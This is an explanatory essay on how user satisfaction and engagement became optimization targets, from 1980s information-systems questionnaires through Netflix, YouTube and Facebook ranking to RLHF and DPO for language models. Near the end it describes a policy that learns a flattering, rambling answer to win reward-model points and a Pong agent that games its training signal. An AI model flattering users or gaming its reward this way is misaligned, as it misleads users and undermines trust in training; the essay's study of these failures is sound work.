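# User satisfaction as an optimization target, from information systems to preference-trained AI models

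## How satisfaction became the measure of an information system's worth

User satisfaction is a user's favourable or unfavourable judgment of a computer system or its output, given in a survey, rating or vote. Since the 1960s, people who build and buy such systems have used it as a substitute for how much good a system does, which they would rather know but usually cannot measure. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers and data processing managers measured satisfaction with questionnaires. Recommender systems, which pick the videos or posts a person sees next, later relied on records of clicks and viewing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now learn partly from people's ratings of their answers. Over the same period, developers went from tracking these measures to building systems that raise them, so it now matters more whether a system that pleases its users also does them good.

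### Some terms

Engagement is observed use that a company counts as a sign of value, such as clicks, watch time, replies or continued conversation. Logs can record engagement, whereas measuring satisfaction requires asking users. People can easily use a system heavily without being satisfied with it. For example, a clerk may loathe a payroll program but spend eight hours a day in it because the job requires it.

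Economists make a related distinction between stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked, and revealed preference, which is what their choices and behaviour suggest they want. This distinction only loosely matches the one between surveys, which collect statements, and logs, which collect behaviour. A rating looks back on something the user has already had, while a stated preference may concern something the person has never tried. A vote between two answers on a screen is both a statement and a choice. Neither kind of evidence is automatically better. If someone says she wants documentaries but watches quiz shows, the viewing log can't show whether she misdescribed her taste or is failing to live up to it.

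A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that can't be measured directly, as exam marks stand in for learning. An organization can monitor a proxy such as satisfaction by collecting scores and investigating the low ones, which may lead it to change training or staffing rather than the software. It can also make satisfaction an optimization target, a quantity that it builds or trains the system to increase. Any change that raises the score then counts as an improvement, even one that a person investigating the problem would have rejected.

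### Good for users by what standard?

Anyone who claims that satisfaction has diverged from users' interests needs a way to judge those interests independently of the satisfaction score. Researchers broadly have three options: ask users how they feel weeks or months later, try to establish what users would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter over, or use an outcome that someone else can check, such as whether the diagnosis was right or the student passed.

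These standards can give different results in a single case, so whether a user's satisfaction diverged from her interests depends on which standard is chosen. Suppose a savings program talks an investor out of selling her shares in a falling market, and she is annoyed and gives it one star. A year later the shares have recovered and she is $8,000 better off than if she had sold, so by the checked outcome the program served her well and her rating was a mistake. But she slept badly for months and still resents the advice, so by her later feelings one star was about right. If she saw all the figures and had time to think, she might or might not decide that the money was worth the worry.

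The choice among them matters because each can mislead. People get used to things, so later feelings can make a bad product look tolerable. Informed judgment is hypothetical, and someone has to decide which facts count and how much reflection is enough. A checked outcome covers only what the checker chose to check, even though it seems the most reliable. It can also reward luck, since the market might have gone on falling.

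### The argument for a substitute

The idea that a user's satisfaction indicates a system's worth comes from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March. *The Measurement of User Information Satisfaction* (Ives, Olson and Baroudi, 1983) traces it to the book's suggestion that a system that meets its user's needs will reinforce the user's satisfaction with it, while a user who does not get the needed information will become dissatisfied and look elsewhere. This is a claim about managers' behaviour, specifically when they stop searching for information. Information systems researchers reversed it, inferring from a manager's satisfaction that the system was useful. That inference also assumes that managers can tell when the information they have is the information they needed.

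Ives and his co-authors ultimately wanted to know about changes in organizational effectiveness, rather than satisfaction itself. They said that the ideal evaluation would trace a system's effect on managers' decisions and then the resulting gains in productivity, but they judged this approach "generally not feasible". In theory, an economist could subtract the costs of developing and running the system from its benefits, but many of the benefits are intangible and hard to convert into money. Some systems, such as a database that managers query for many different purposes, support decisions too varied to assess. Even where data on success could exist, organizations have often not recorded them. Satisfaction was potentially measurable, and they considered it a "generally acceptable" surrogate.

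They also considered a rival substitute, the amount of use. If people can choose whether to use a system, they will avoid one they find unreliable, and its usage will reflect that. But managers also use systems because their superiors insist, because it is politically expedient, or because a printout helps them justify a poor decision afterwards, and in those cases usage is weak evidence of a system's worth.

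The argument so far treats satisfaction as a proxy for a system's worth. Ives and colleagues then make a much stronger claim, that a technically good system which its users perceive as poor "is a poor system". If users' judgment determines whether a system is good, satisfaction cannot diverge from the system's worth. The paper needs only the weaker claim that satisfaction is a proxy, but the two have been easy to confuse ever since.

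The users in these studies were employees, mostly managers and clerks, and their satisfaction served as a proxy for the system's value to their employer. A system could make a firm more profitable while making its clerks' work duller, but the theory did not account for the clerks' interests separately.

### The questionnaires

Early studies often asked for a single overall rating, while others asked for a dollar value. In 1974 Charles Gallagher asked 75 managers in one company how much particular reports were worth to them in dollars, which economists would call a stated preference. As Ives and colleagues recount, 30 percent did not answer, saying they did not know what information systems cost. The estimates he did get varied enormously, and they agreed too weakly with the same managers' ratings on descriptive adjectives for both to be measures of the same thing.

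The questionnaire the field adopted began as Sammy Pearson's 1977 doctoral thesis. Pearson compiled a list of factors from earlier research, had three data processing professionals review it, and compared it with incidents that 32 managers had described in interviews. James Bailey and Pearson published the result, a questionnaire covering 39 factors, in *Development of a Tool for Measuring and Analyzing Computer User Satisfaction* (1983). Many of the factors concern the output, such as its accuracy, timeliness and completeness. Others concern the people and arrangements around the computer, such as the attitude of the data processing staff, the training they give, how the department charges for its services, and the involvement of top management.

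For each of 39 factors, the respondent sees four pairs of opposed adjectives, making 156 items in all. Each pair has seven blanks between its adjectives, and the respondent ticks the one that fits, a format psychologists call a semantic differential. Under "reliability of output information", for example, the pairs are consistent–inconsistent, high–low, superior–inferior and sufficient–insufficient. Pearson also asked how important each factor was, intending to weight the answers, but the weighted and unweighted totals were so close that the weights added nothing. *User Information Satisfaction* (Ives, Olson and Baroudi, 1983) collected the printed forms in a booklet for other researchers. Respondents are told on the forms to work rapidly and rely on their first impressions.

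The full questionnaire took 20 to 30 minutes, and Ives and his co-authors wanted to shorten it. They mailed it to 800 production managers in American manufacturing firms, and 280 completed it. They also sent a four-question measure of satisfaction at a different time. They then ranked the scales (their word for Pearson's factors) by how consistent each scale's items were with one another, how well the scale correlated with the four-question measure, and how well it correlated with the total of all the other scales. They dropped the six scales that did badly on two of these three criteria. They also cut the items per scale from four to two, using half of a sample of 200 to choose the items and the other half to check the choice. For a still shorter version, they kept 13 scales with two items each. The total on this short form correlated at 0.90 with the scales they had left out.

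Security of data was one of the six discarded scales, although Pearson's managers had ranked it as moderately important. It correlated at 0.42 with the rest of the questionnaire, compared with 0.83 for reliability of output. Dropping it was ordinary good practice in test construction, since a scale that correlates weakly with the others adds mostly noise to the total. But this practice favours qualities that are part of a user's general impression of a system, and it tends to remove those that users rarely notice until something goes wrong.

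By the late 1980s many people worked at their own terminals and had less to do with a data processing department. William Doll and Gholamreza Torkzadeh wrote a questionnaire for them in 1988. They started with 40 items, cut these to 18 after a pilot with 96 users, and kept 12 after surveying 618 users in 44 companies. *A Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the End-User Computing Satisfaction Instrument*, a 1994 follow-up, lists the five components that the items cover: content, accuracy, format, ease of use and timeliness. Doll and Torkzadeh left out the earlier questions about staff and their manners, added ease of use, and brought back format, which Ives and his co-authors had dropped along with security. The meaning of "satisfaction" in a given study thus depended quite heavily on which questionnaire the researcher used.

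### From ticks to a score

*A Short Form Measure of User Information Satisfaction* (Baroudi and Orlikowski, 1987) explains how to score the 13 scales. Each item gets a score from −3 to +3, with 0 as neutral. A scale's score is the average of its two items, and the total is the sum of the 13 scale scores, ranging from −39 to +39. The scales also fall into three groups, each with a subtotal from −3 to +3 that is the average of its scale scores.

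In an invented example, Anna, who works in payroll, rates the accuracy of output as "quite accurate" (+2) and "extremely high" (+3), so her score on that scale is the average, 2.5. She rates the other 12 scales in the same way. Her reports are nearly always right, but she finds the computer staff slow and short-tempered. Her colleague Ben likes the staff very much but keeps finding errors in his reports.

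| Group of scales | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Information product (5 scales) | average 2.2, sum 11 | average −0.8, sum −4 |
| Staff and services (5 scales) | average −0.8, sum −4 | average 2.2, sum 11 |
| Knowledge and involvement (3 scales) | average 1.0, sum 3 | average 1.0, sum 3 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Both clerks score 10, a little under the mean of 10.8 that Baroudi and Orlikowski found when 358 employees of 26 New York organizations filled in the form. Because the total is a plain sum, agreeable staff can make up for wrong figures, and a manager has to read the subtotals to see this.

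Baroudi and Orlikowski wanted managers to read the subtotals. In one of their two case studies, two departments of a paper manufacturer they call Forest Products used the same system for customers' payments and credit. Six users in accounts receivable gave it an average total of 24.70. Ten users in the credit department gave it 6.80, and their subtotal for staff and services was slightly below zero. When the researchers asked about the difference, they learned that accounts receivable had a stable staff, many of whom had helped to design the system and knew the computer staff personally. The credit department had high turnover, almost no contact with the computer staff and only informal training from colleagues. The company's own employees recommended a formal training programme and a tutorial that new staff could work through alone.

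This is a clear example of monitoring. The company used the score to locate the problem and interviews to find its cause, and the proposed remedy addressed that cause. Baroudi and Orlikowski called the scores "no more than a gauge" and thought a survey by itself had limited diagnostic value. They even suggested that managers who wanted only a general indication might do better to ask one question, with answers from 1 to 5. Even so, their research centre at New York University had received more than sixty requests for satisfaction measures in the previous year, mostly from practitioners.

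### The DeLone and McLean model

At the first International Conference on Information Systems, in 1980, Peter Keen asked what the field's dependent variable was, meaning what all its studies were trying to explain. DeLone and McLean (1992), in *Information Systems Success*, searched the literature for an answer and reported nearly as many measures of success as studies. They sorted 100 empirical studies, mostly from 1981 to 1987, into six categories drawn from communication theory. Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver had distinguished how accurately a system transmits a message, how well it conveys the meaning, and how it affects the receiver. Richard Mason had then divided the effect on the receiver into a series of events, from receiving the information to acting on it.

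| Category | Typical measures | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| System quality | response time, reliability, ease of use | 12 |
| Information quality | accuracy, relevance, timeliness of reports | 9 |
| Use | number of queries, connect time, reported frequency | 27 |
| User satisfaction | Bailey and Pearson's questionnaire, single ratings | 33 |
| Individual impact | quality and speed of decisions, willingness to pay | 39 |
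| Organizational impact | costs, profits, return on investment | 20 |

Some studies appear in more than one row, though only 28 of the 100 measured success in more than one category. To measure use, several researchers had computers count a manager's queries or minutes online, which would now be called engagement data. DeLone and McLean accepted such counts as a measure of success only when use was voluntary, and turned to satisfaction when it was compulsory.

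Individual impact has more entries than satisfaction, but they are spread across many different measures, and 24 of the 39 come from laboratory experiments, typically with students. Satisfaction was probably the most widely used single measure, and DeLone and McLean gave three reasons: it is hard to deny the success of a system that its users say they like, Bailey and Pearson had supplied a reliable tool that allowed comparison between studies, and most other measures were either conceptually weak or hard to obtain. Ives and his colleagues had already made the last argument in 1983, but DeLone and McLean were now using it to explain what a whole field had done.

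DeLone and McLean's categories overlapped. Bailey and Pearson's questionnaire covers accuracy and response time, so a satisfaction score includes users' opinions of information quality and system quality. Li (1997) later sorted the questionnaire's 39 factors into DeLone and McLean's categories, and put response time, data security and the correction of errors under system quality.

DeLone and McLean then joined the six boxes with arrows. System quality and information quality, separately and together, affect both use and satisfaction, which also affect each other. Use and satisfaction both lead to individual impact (a change in how a person understands, decides or performs), which eventually leads to organizational impact. Satisfaction is therefore both a component of success and a supposed cause of the later components, and a researcher who measures it alone has measured only an intermediate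 stage. The dispute in Nancy Melone's critique and the validity studies is over how far a high satisfaction score predicts the later stages.

DeLone and McLean gave an example of what goes wrong when researchers ignore the other boxes. Many studies tested whether users who help design a system end up more satisfied, and the results were mixed. DeLone and McLean pointed out that the systems in such studies may differ in quality, and people are unhappy with a bad system even if they helped design it. A study that measures only participation and satisfaction cannot separate the effect of participation from that of system quality. They also noted that satisfaction scores vary with people's attitudes to computers in general, and advised researchers to measure those attitudes and allow for them.

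Proposals to amend the model came quickly. In *A Respecification and Extension of the DeLone and McLean Model* (1997), Peter Seddon objected that its arrows carried two meanings. An arrow could mean that one thing happens before another, as when people use a system before they are satisfied or dissatisfied with it (a process reading), or that more of one thing produces more of another (a variance reading). The distinction is important for use, because people must use a system to benefit from it, but someone who spends twice as long with it does not necessarily benefit twice as much.

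*The DeLone and McLean Model of Information Systems Success* (DeLone and McLean, 2003) updated the model in response, and *Information Systems Success Measurement* (DeLone and McLean, 2016) explains the changes. DeLone and McLean defended the mixture of process and variance readings as a strength, but added "intention to use" beside use. In the updated model, a good experience raises satisfaction, satisfaction raises the intention to use the system again, and that intention affects later use. They also added service quality, the support users get from computer staff, which Pearson's questionnaire had counted as part of satisfaction. Finally, they merged individual and organizational impact into one final category, "net benefits".

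The merger was a response to critics who wanted to add further levels of impact, on work groups, industries, consumers or society. DeLone and McLean preferred one category to six and let evaluators choose which level to examine. The "net" in "net benefits" means that costs count as well as gains. They later changed the name to "net impacts" because they thought "benefits" still suggested only good results. Their examples include better decisions, higher productivity, lower costs and consumer welfare, and nearly all are outcomes that a third party could check. They include little about how users feel later or what they would want on reflection.

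Net benefits also brought feedback into the model. Arrows now run from this final box back to use and satisfaction, meaning that good results lead people to use the system more and like it better, while bad results do the opposite. If this is right, a system that serves people badly will eventually lose their approval, but only to the extent that they notice the bad results and trace them to the system. A clerk will probably find out that a report is wrong, but may not notice that a system has slowly made their judgment worse.

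DeLone and McLean (2004), in *Measuring e-Commerce Success*, applied the model to online shops, where the user is a customer whose gain is separate from the seller's. In their 2016 account, they added arrows from use and satisfaction back to the quality of the system, its information and its service. These arrows represent maintenance, in which users find faults and ask for changes, and somebody decides which changes to make.

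## How recommender systems came to optimize what users respond to

Bailey and Pearson's questionnaire took an employee up to half an hour to fill in, whereas a company that runs a website can collect evidence about its users whenever they use it. Some of this evidence is explicit feedback, which users give on purpose, such as star ratings. Far more is implicit feedback, such as the clicks, pauses and viewing times that a system records as people use it. Netflix built its recommendations on explicit feedback and later relied mostly on implicit feedback. YouTube began with clicks and views and eventually turned to asking users what they thought.

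### Netflix and the star rating

In 2006 Netflix, which then mainly rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its members' ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. Contestants received about 100 million past ratings, from one to five stars, and Netflix scored their predictions against ratings it had held back. It used root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Predicting each film's average rating for every member gave an error of about 1.05 stars, and Cinematch's error was 0.95. Winning required an error of about 0.86, roughly a tenth of a star below Cinematch's, and thousands of teams spent up to three years trying to reach it.

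In *Big & Personal* (2013), an account of Netflix's methods from inside the company, Xavier Amatriain calls this error a "proxy question" that was easier to evaluate than the quality of recommendations. The proxy was odd partly because it gave the same weight to misjudging a film that a member would never pick and misjudging the film at the top of her list, though only the film at the top was likely to affect what she watched. Ratings are also noisy, since people do not always give the same film the same score twice. This limits how accurate any prediction can be, and Amatriain thought the prize threshold was fairly close to the limit.

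Netflix adopted two algorithms from the team that led after the first year. It tested some of the new methods in the winning entry, which blended hundreds of models, but the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. By then the company was also less interested in predicting ratings. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that in the DVD business, a rating was the main sign that a member had watched a film. With streaming, Netflix could see what each member played, when and on which device, and which recommendations they passed over.

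According to Variety, Todd Yellin, Netflix's vice president of product, told journalists in March 2017 that members gave documentaries five stars and silly movies three, but watched the silly movies more often. Yellin concluded that "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important."

Past viewing is surely a good predictor of what a member will play tonight, because both are viewing behavior. But a viewing log can't show whether a silly movie serves her better than a documentary. If she wishes she watched more documentaries, a home page that has stopped offering them leaves her worse off.

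A few weeks later Netflix replaced stars with thumbs. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* attributes the change to confusion. Many members did not realize that Netflix used their stars to personalize suggestions, because stars on shopping and review sites show the average of everyone's ratings. In tests, thumbs produced 200 percent more ratings, or three times as many, but we can't tell from this whether a thumb is better evidence than a star. The meaning of a rating also changed, because members had used stars to grade a film and now used a thumbs-up to ask for more films like it.

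Netflix judges changes to its recommendations by A/B tests, experiments that assign users at random to different versions of a product and compare their behaviour. The tests typically run for two to six months, and Netflix counts a new algorithm as better if members watch more and fewer of them cancel. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt defend this by arguing that, because all of Netflix's revenue then came from monthly fees and cancelling was easy, maximizing revenue was "fairly equivalent" to maximizing the value members got. Their argument resembles the one information systems researchers took from Cyert and March, that satisfied users stay and dissatisfied ones look elsewhere.

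Retention is hard to measure precisely. If about half the members in a test stay, Netflix needs roughly 2 million people in each group to detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, so it relies on viewing time, which is strongly correlated with retention. Viewing time is a proxy for retention, which is a proxy for revenue, which is a proxy for value, and each proxy is imperfect. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that many gains in viewing were too small to affect retention, and that counting hours gives far too much credit to long series. Retention also includes members who have forgotten they are paying.

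They remark that offering a few compelling choices works, though this is very different from what customers ask for, which includes as much choice as possible. "Works" here means doing well in these tests. If members had some interest in a wide choice that affected neither their viewing nor their subscriptions, the tests would miss it.

### Clicks and dwell time in web search

People rarely rate a page of search results, so search engineers learned to infer satisfaction from behaviour. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the usual rules. A click on the top result suggests that the user is satisfied, and so does a dwell time, the time spent on a page after clicking, of more than 30 seconds. Typing a similar query soon afterwards suggests that the user is dissatisfied.

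People click on a page based on its title, before they have seen the page itself. Dwell time corrects this weakness of clicks, but a user can also spend 30 seconds on a page looking for something that isn't there. More searching can be a bad sign too, as Microsoft found when a Bing experiment gave people worse search results and they searched more.

These rules are less reliable now that many search engines put an AI-generated overview above the links. If someone reads a linked page for two minutes, the overview may have failed to answer her question, or it may have made her curious about a related one. If the overview answered her question fully, she may not click any link.

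Wang and colleagues tested how well the old signals still predict satisfaction. They collected 6,589 searches from a commercial search engine, where a pop-up had asked users to rate the overview from one to five, and kept a fifth of them for testing. They compared predicted satisfaction with users' ratings, using a correlation on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. A rule based on dwell time reached 0.29, and a rule based on clicks and repeated queries reached 0.18. The best conventional machine-learning models, which combined many behaviours, reached about 0.41. The researchers' own system reached 0.46, using a language model to interpret users' behaviour in light of the query, the overview and the pages they had seen. Context helps, but even a correlation of 0.46 leaves nearly four fifths of the variation in ratings unexplained.

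### YouTube: clicks, watch time, then surveys

In its early days YouTube recommended whatever had the most views. It then personalized its suggestions, but still chose them largely by clicks. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compares this to recommending a television programme because many people had flipped past it while channel surfing. Uploaders had learned to exploit the system with misleading titles and thumbnails. In March 2012 YouTube made time watched the main signal and gave clicks a smaller role, and later that year it made a similar change to its search ranking.

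Views on YouTube fell by 20 percent immediately after the change. Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who worked on it, went back and forth between pride and panic, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. He calmed down when he saw from the data that as many people were visiting as before and were watching for longer.

In another 2012 post for video makers, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube wrote that if people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found." It added that more watching brings more opportunities for revenue. The system favored videos that kept people on YouTube, crediting each video for the viewing that followed it as well as for its own minutes, so making a video longer or shorter did not in itself help.

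Watch time was a better proxy than clicks, because a misleading thumbnail can get people to click on a video but not to watch it for twenty minutes. But like Netflix's viewing hours, watch time includes time people spend on things they later wish they had skipped. By 2019 critics were blaming it for rewarding outlandish videos. When Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was introducing new metrics, the company would not say whether it had abandoned watch time.

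In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Goodrow conceded that "not all watchtime is equal" and described how YouTube had tried to tell good viewing from bad. It asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos that earn four or five as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict what every other viewer would have said. To check the model, engineers hold back some real answers and compare them with its predictions.

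The surveys made satisfaction a target that the system optimizes. At the paper manufacturer that Baroudi and Orlikowski studied, people read the scores and decided what to do about them, whereas YouTube's system uses predicted scores directly in choosing what people see next. The predictions also depend on people who answer surveys, who may differ from those who ignore them. Testing the predictions on held-back answers doesn't solve this problem, because those answers also come from people who chose to respond.

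Goodrow also acknowledged that satisfaction is sometimes the wrong goal. A viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube would rather not recommend it. For news and information, the company therefore has human evaluators rate the quality of videos and channels under published guidelines. It trains another model on those ratings and gives its predictions priority over clicks, watch time and surveys. YouTube thus relies on accuracy, a checked outcome in the previous section's terms, where it does not trust users' approval.

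He reported that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, compared with setting no limits. This complicates the idea that improving quality reduces viewing. If it holds more generally, optimizing for short-term viewing can lead to less viewing over time. But this is one result from YouTube's own data, and the company had an interest in publishing it.

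### How a ranking score works

A feed has to put posts in order, and a person can respond to each one in many ways. She might like it, comment on it, share it, hide it or scroll past. Engineers need to turn all these possibilities into a single number. For each post that the system might show, a model estimates the probability that this particular user will take each action, based on records of what she and others have done before. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

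score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

Amatriain gives an early and very simple scoring formula from Netflix, in which a film's score is a weighted sum of its popularity and the member's predicted rating. On a social feed, the weights are points assigned to the ways a user might respond to a post, and the post's score is its expected total for that user.

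Facebook's weights for user responses are the best documented. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would change its goal from helping people find relevant content to encouraging "meaningful social interactions". He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to get more from it. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021) later published the points assigned to each response, taken from internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction such as the heart or the angry face 5, a share without added text 5, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook then adjusted the total according to how closely the people involved were connected.

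Suppose the system is choosing between two posts for a user, Maria. One is a neighbour's summary of the new bus timetable, which she would find useful. The other is a complaint about dogs in the park, which is likely to draw her into an argument. The probabilities below are invented, and the example includes only likes and comments.

| | Bus timetable | Dogs in the park |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that Maria likes it | 40% | 8% |
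| Probability that Maria comments | 1% | 5% |
| Score if a comment is worth 30 | 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.08 + 1.50 = 1.58 |
| Score if a comment is worth 5 | 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 | 0.08 + 0.25 = 0.33 |

Maria is five times as likely to like the timetable, and so are other users with similar habits. If a comment is worth 30 points, as at Facebook, the argument still ranks first by a wide margin, but if it is worth 5, the timetable does. The order flips when a comment is worth eight likes, even though the predictions stay the same. More accurate predictions would not help anyone decide whether a comment is worth more than that. The answer depends on what comments are good for, and on whether a quarrel about dogs counts as a meaningful interaction.

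People comment much less often than they like posts, so with equal weights comments would hardly affect the ranking. A large weight on comments mostly makes up for this rarity, but deciding that rare actions should have as much influence as common ones is also a value judgment.

Facebook's own staff came to doubt its weights. According to the Journal, company researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it did well under the new system. The Washington Post's *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"* (2021), which also drew on internal documents, reports that from 2017 Facebook counted an angry reaction as five likes, the same as a heart, so users who objected to a post with an angry face helped spread it. Facebook lowered the angry reaction to four likes in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately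 likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. In 2020 the company cut all the reactions to one and a half likes, then cut anger to zero that September. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

Companies can also use data to set the weights. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) adjusts them to maximize a "North Star" measure, such as long-term retention or growth. This could determine how many likes a comment is worth for keeping users on the platform. Someone still has to choose the goal, and a company that chose users' later well-being instead of retention might get quite different weights.

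### How current feeds combine behaviour and surveys

The companies now describe their aim as long-term satisfaction and treat engagement as evidence of it. Netflix (2024) says that pushing too hard for clicks can promote clickbait and harm long-term satisfaction. Its engineers instead build a "proxy reward", a score based on many kinds of user action, and keep revising it as they learn what those actions imply. On its help page, Netflix still lists "how long you enjoyed a Netflix title" among its signals, assuming that people enjoy what they watch.

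YouTube now uses surveys alongside click-through rate (the share of people shown a video who click on it) and watch time, according to Search Engine Journal. Todd Beaupré, a director at the company, said the aim was to learn how viewers feel as well as what they do. YouTube no longer has a single list of weights for these signals, and Beaupré said in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* that the importance of each signal varies between people, and for the same person at different times. Time spent may matter more on a television, while a like may be more informative on a phone, where it is easier to give. Surveys also pick up complaints that viewing data can miss. Viewers told YouTube that they saw the same recommendations too often, and the company tested hard limits on repetition in response.

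The meaning of "satisfaction" in these descriptions is less clear. A YouTube employee quoted in Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work* said the company maximizes long-term satisfaction "so viewers keep coming back". If a company also measures satisfaction by whether viewers come back, the new goal is close to Netflix's retention measure from 2015.

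In a recent Google paper, *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used survey answers to evaluate short descriptions of users' interests, and behavior to evaluate the recommendations based on them. A language model wrote the descriptions for people on a video platform with billions of users. Of the thousands of users surveyed, over 80 percent said their description very or extremely closely matched the videos they had watched, and 71 percent were strongly interested in seeing more on the topic. In an A/B test lasting over 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04 percent and the number of active users by 0.03 percent.

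The paper presents those two increases as a gain in "viewer value". The survey answers concern whether the descriptions were accurate and appealing, so they don't show that people were glad to have watched the extra videos. They may well have been, and the researchers trained their model on the histories of users with enough "high-satisfaction" viewing, so the platform does keep some record of satisfaction. But the main results are counts of use, which DeLone and McLean accepted as a measure only when use was voluntary. Viewers are free to leave a video platform, so their use is voluntary, though the condition was meant for managers deciding whether to consult a database that nobody had designed to keep them using it. Only a few experiments have tested whether adding surveys to a ranking leaves users better off.

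## How human preferences became a training reward for language models

A recommender system picks from existing videos or posts, and its engineers can often look up how earlier viewers responded to each one. A language model writes a new answer to nearly every question, so developers who want to train it on people's approval have to predict how people would judge text that nobody has read yet. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the language model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

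### From a choice to a score

Preference training normally starts from a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a vast amount of text and has then practised on example answers. From there the procedure has four steps:

1. The developers give the model a prompt and have it write two answers, A and B.
2. A person reads both and picks the better one.
3. After collecting thousands of such choices, the developers train a reward model on them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r, which should be higher for answers that people tend to pick.
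4. The language model, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Step 3 needs a rule connecting scores to choices. The usual one is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

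When the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent, and it rises toward 100 percent as A's lead grows. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win.

Suppose someone asks whether they can eat rice left on the counter overnight. Answer A is to throw it away, because bacteria in cooked rice can leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy. Answer B is that it is probably fine if it smells all right. A half-trained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69 percent.

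The person then chooses, and the developers calculate a loss, a number that is large when the prediction was bad:

loss = −log(chance the reward model gave to the choice the person made)

The loss is −log(0.69), or 0.37, if the person picks A, and −log(0.31), or 1.17, if the person picks B. Training raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the reward model had given to the rejected response. An unexpected vote for B therefore changes the scores more than twice as much as the expected vote for A.

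The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both would change nothing. A person who picks the better of two useless answers therefore supplies the same data as one who picks the better of two excellent answers. On Bailey and Pearson's questionnaire, by contrast, zero meant neutral and a negative score meant dissatisfaction.

The gap between two answers' scores reflects how consistently people choose one over the other, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters. If 95 percent of people reject an answer because of a clumsy phrase, the formula puts the two answers 2.9 points apart. If an answer contains a dangerous error that only specialists notice, and the vote splits 55 to 45, the gap is 0.2 points.

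### The penalty for straying

In step 4, the policy may stumble on text unlike anything people compared, where the reward model's scores are little better than guesses. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and train the policy to maximize the average of:

r − β × log(policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of the answer)

The average of the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The developers choose β, which sets how strongly that difference is penalized.

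Suppose the policy hits on answer C, which compliments the person on a thoughtful question and then rambles about food safety. The reward model gives it 1.8, well above A's 1.2. The policy has become a million times as likely as the starting model to write C, but only twice as likely to write A. (A factor of a million is less extreme than it sounds, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words.)

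| | Answer A | Answer C |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Log of the probability ratio | 0.69 | 13.8 |
| Score after penalty, β = 0.02 | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| Score after penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.13 | 0.42 |

C still wins with the weak penalty, but A wins with the stronger one. But the penalty measures only how unusual an answer is for the starting model, so an excellent answer that the starting model almost never wrote would get as large a penalty as C.

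### Direct preference optimization

Developers can also skip the reward model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed. They asked what the rewards would have to be if a given policy were already the best possible one under the objective above. The answer is that each reward equals β times the log of the probability ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference. What is left is a loss that contains only probabilities from the policy and the starting model, and developers can train the policy on people's choices directly:

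loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(s_chosen − s_rejected)))), where s = β × log(policy's probability / starting model's probability)

In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), this method matched or beat the longer procedure at controlling the sentiment of text, summarizing and answering in dialogue. It also uses much less computing. The target is the same, since the policy still learns whatever people's choices happened to favour.

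### Backflips, summaries and instructions

Researchers first made the method work on a large scale with simulated robots and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) concerns tasks where people can recognize success but can't easily define or demonstrate it, such as a robot scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough version might satisfy the function without doing what anyone wanted. The method uses people's preferences instead of a hand-written reward.

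Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of clips, each a second or two long, usually deciding within five seconds. The researchers asked them to compare clips rather than score them because people found it much easier to make comparisons consistently. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward. The researchers also taught one robot to do backflips by making 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour.

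They also found they had to keep collecting judgments as the policy changed. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start, a policy playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. The researchers could recognize this as a failure partly because Pong, unlike most writing, has a score to check against.

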